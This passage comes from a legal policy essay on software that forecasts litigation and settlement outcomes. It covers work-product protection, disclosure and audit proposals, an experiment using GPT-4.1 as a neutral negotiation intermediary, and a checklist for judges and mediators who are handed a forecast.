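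Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, ask whether the work-product doctrine should cover what a program produces. The doctrine protects lawyers' privacy and their incentive to prepare. If opponents could read a lawyer's notes, she might write down only her client's strengths, or write nothing, and lawyers would prepare less if opponents could use their work. Engstrom and Gelbach think both reasons are weaker for software. A program's results don't change because an opponent might see them, and a lawyer who only enters the basic facts and presses a key has exercised little judgment. Some courts also protect only material prepared for a particular lawsuit, and a company may have built the tool for all its lawsuits.

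Their argument applies better to a claims-valuing program than to a chatbot. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a forecast may describe her client's weakest point and the arguments she plans to make, so revealing the exchange would expose her strategy. She can also slant the question or avoid asking it, even though the software won't slant its answer.

American procedure already has one disclosure rule that mostly helps with settlement. Defendants in federal civil cases must hand over any insurance policy that might cover a judgment, even though the policy usually has no bearing on who was at fault. The rule's drafters wanted both sides to value the case realistically. Disclosing a forecast could serve the same purpose, although a forecast is an opinion that someone paid for rather than an existing contract.

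The main objection to making parties share every forecast is that they would get less from buying forecasts, so they may stop. Engstrom and Gelbach point out that judges would in effect be setting innovation policy, because their rulings would determine how much forecasting software is worth. They also quote a warning that forced cooperation could stop lawyers from representing their clients effectively.

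Claimants may not need the rule, either. Engstrom and Gelbach expect one-sided forecasts to help the side that has them, but call this a contestable intuition. In their model, plaintiffs don't adjust their demands when defendants start using the technology. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the insurer's saving turned into a loss once claimants learned from its offers. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when a repeat player faces someone without a lawyer. Engstrom and Gelbach similarly argue that when forecasts are used to choose a court, judges need to step in only if one side has far more resources.

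A narrower, less burdensome rule would let a party keep its forecasts private unless it used one to justify an offer. It would then have to hand over the inputs and every other forecast it had run on that claim. This would stop an insurer from showing claimants only the forecasts that favor it. The insurer could avoid the rule by never mentioning its software, but then it could not use the forecast to make a low offer seem more credible.

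### Audits and Alexander's proposals

Regulators could also require insurers and vendors to audit their forecasts by group and report the results. The companies would bear the cost and probably pass some of it on to customers. The main objection, raised earlier, is that a forecast that accurately predicts discriminatory awards can pass an audit. Small vendors may also have too few cases for a reliable result. Audits therefore suit large insurers best, and should cover settlements as well as judgments.

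Alexander's proposals concern people whom a forecast might leave without a lawyer. She suggests training programs more heavily on unusual claims that won, so that they don't predict that every new kind of case will lose. Developers would make this change, but it could harm clients by damaging calibration. Suppose the data include 100 unusual claims, five of which won. If a developer counts each winner ten times, the program trains on 50 wins and 95 losses and estimates the chance of winning at about 34% instead of 5%. A claimant who believed that estimate might refuse a good settlement. It would be safer to leave the probability alone and add a warning that the training data include few similar cases.

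She also proposes that no law firm turn a client away on the basis of a forecast alone. This takes only a lawyer's time, but a busy lawyer may glance at the file and follow the program anyway. The rule would work better if the firm sometimes took on cases that the program had rejected, which would also show whether its low estimates were right.

Two more of her ideas need outside money. Large law firms could spend part of their pro bono budgets on forecasting tools for poorer clients, though that would take resources from people who need a lawyer now. Government agencies could track which kinds of cases private lawyers stop accepting and bring some of those cases themselves. Taxpayers would pay for this, and the choice of cases could change with each administration.

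### A neutral intermediary

A program could also help both sides without giving either a forecast. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested what they call an information fiduciary, a third party that each side can confide in without the other learning what it said. They paired up 344 people online to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the pair's agreement was final. In the other half, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

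People have less to fear from being frank after they have agreed on a deal. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could ask for more. Once the price is fixed, she can admit the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. If the new proposal is worse, she can keep the old deal.

Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and mostly added terms about when to pay and how to transfer the domain. Participants who had the model's help rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others, and also rated their deals as fairer. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention or from being told that the new deal was good for both sides. The stakes were modest, and nobody had to carry out the terms.

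The experiment involved no legal dispute and no forecast, so it is only indirect evidence about settlements. Injury and employment settlements contain terms besides the amount, such as the payment date, a job reference or a promise of confidentiality. A neutral program might improve those terms, but it would do little about an unfair amount. The claimant who took $30,000 because she had run out of money might get it within a week instead of two months, but she would still be $10,000 below her walk-away value. An insurer that paid for the program would also have to convince claimants that it could not see what they had told the program.

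### Questions to ask when someone produces a forecast

A judge, mediator or legal aid lawyer often has only a few minutes to assess a forecast. They can use these questions without knowing how the software works.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What does the number estimate? | A court award, a typical past settlement and the least this person will accept are three different things. |
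| Whose account of the facts went in? | Ask for a second run using the other side's account. If the number moves a lot, the dispute is about the facts. |
| Are there other forecasts for this claim? | A party may have run several and shown only the one that helps it. |
| How did it do on later cases like this one? | Ask how many cases there were, and how often the most common outcome would have been the right guess. |
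| Which cases did it learn from? | Defaults, private settlements recorded as losses, and guilty pleas can all make a contested case look weaker than it is. |
| What does the law provide if her account is true? | Write that sum next to the forecast, so that everyone can see how much she would be giving up. |
| Has anyone compared its errors between groups? | If not, be more careful where past awards may have been unequal. |
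| Would the deal still look fair if the chance were ten points higher or lower? | If not, the forecast is too uncertain to settle the matter by itself. |
| Has the person who will sign seen the forecast? | Ask her to explain in her own words what she could win, what she could lose and how long it would take. |
| What happens to her if she refuses today? | If she would lose her home or stay in jail, look first for emergency funds, an interim payment or bail. |
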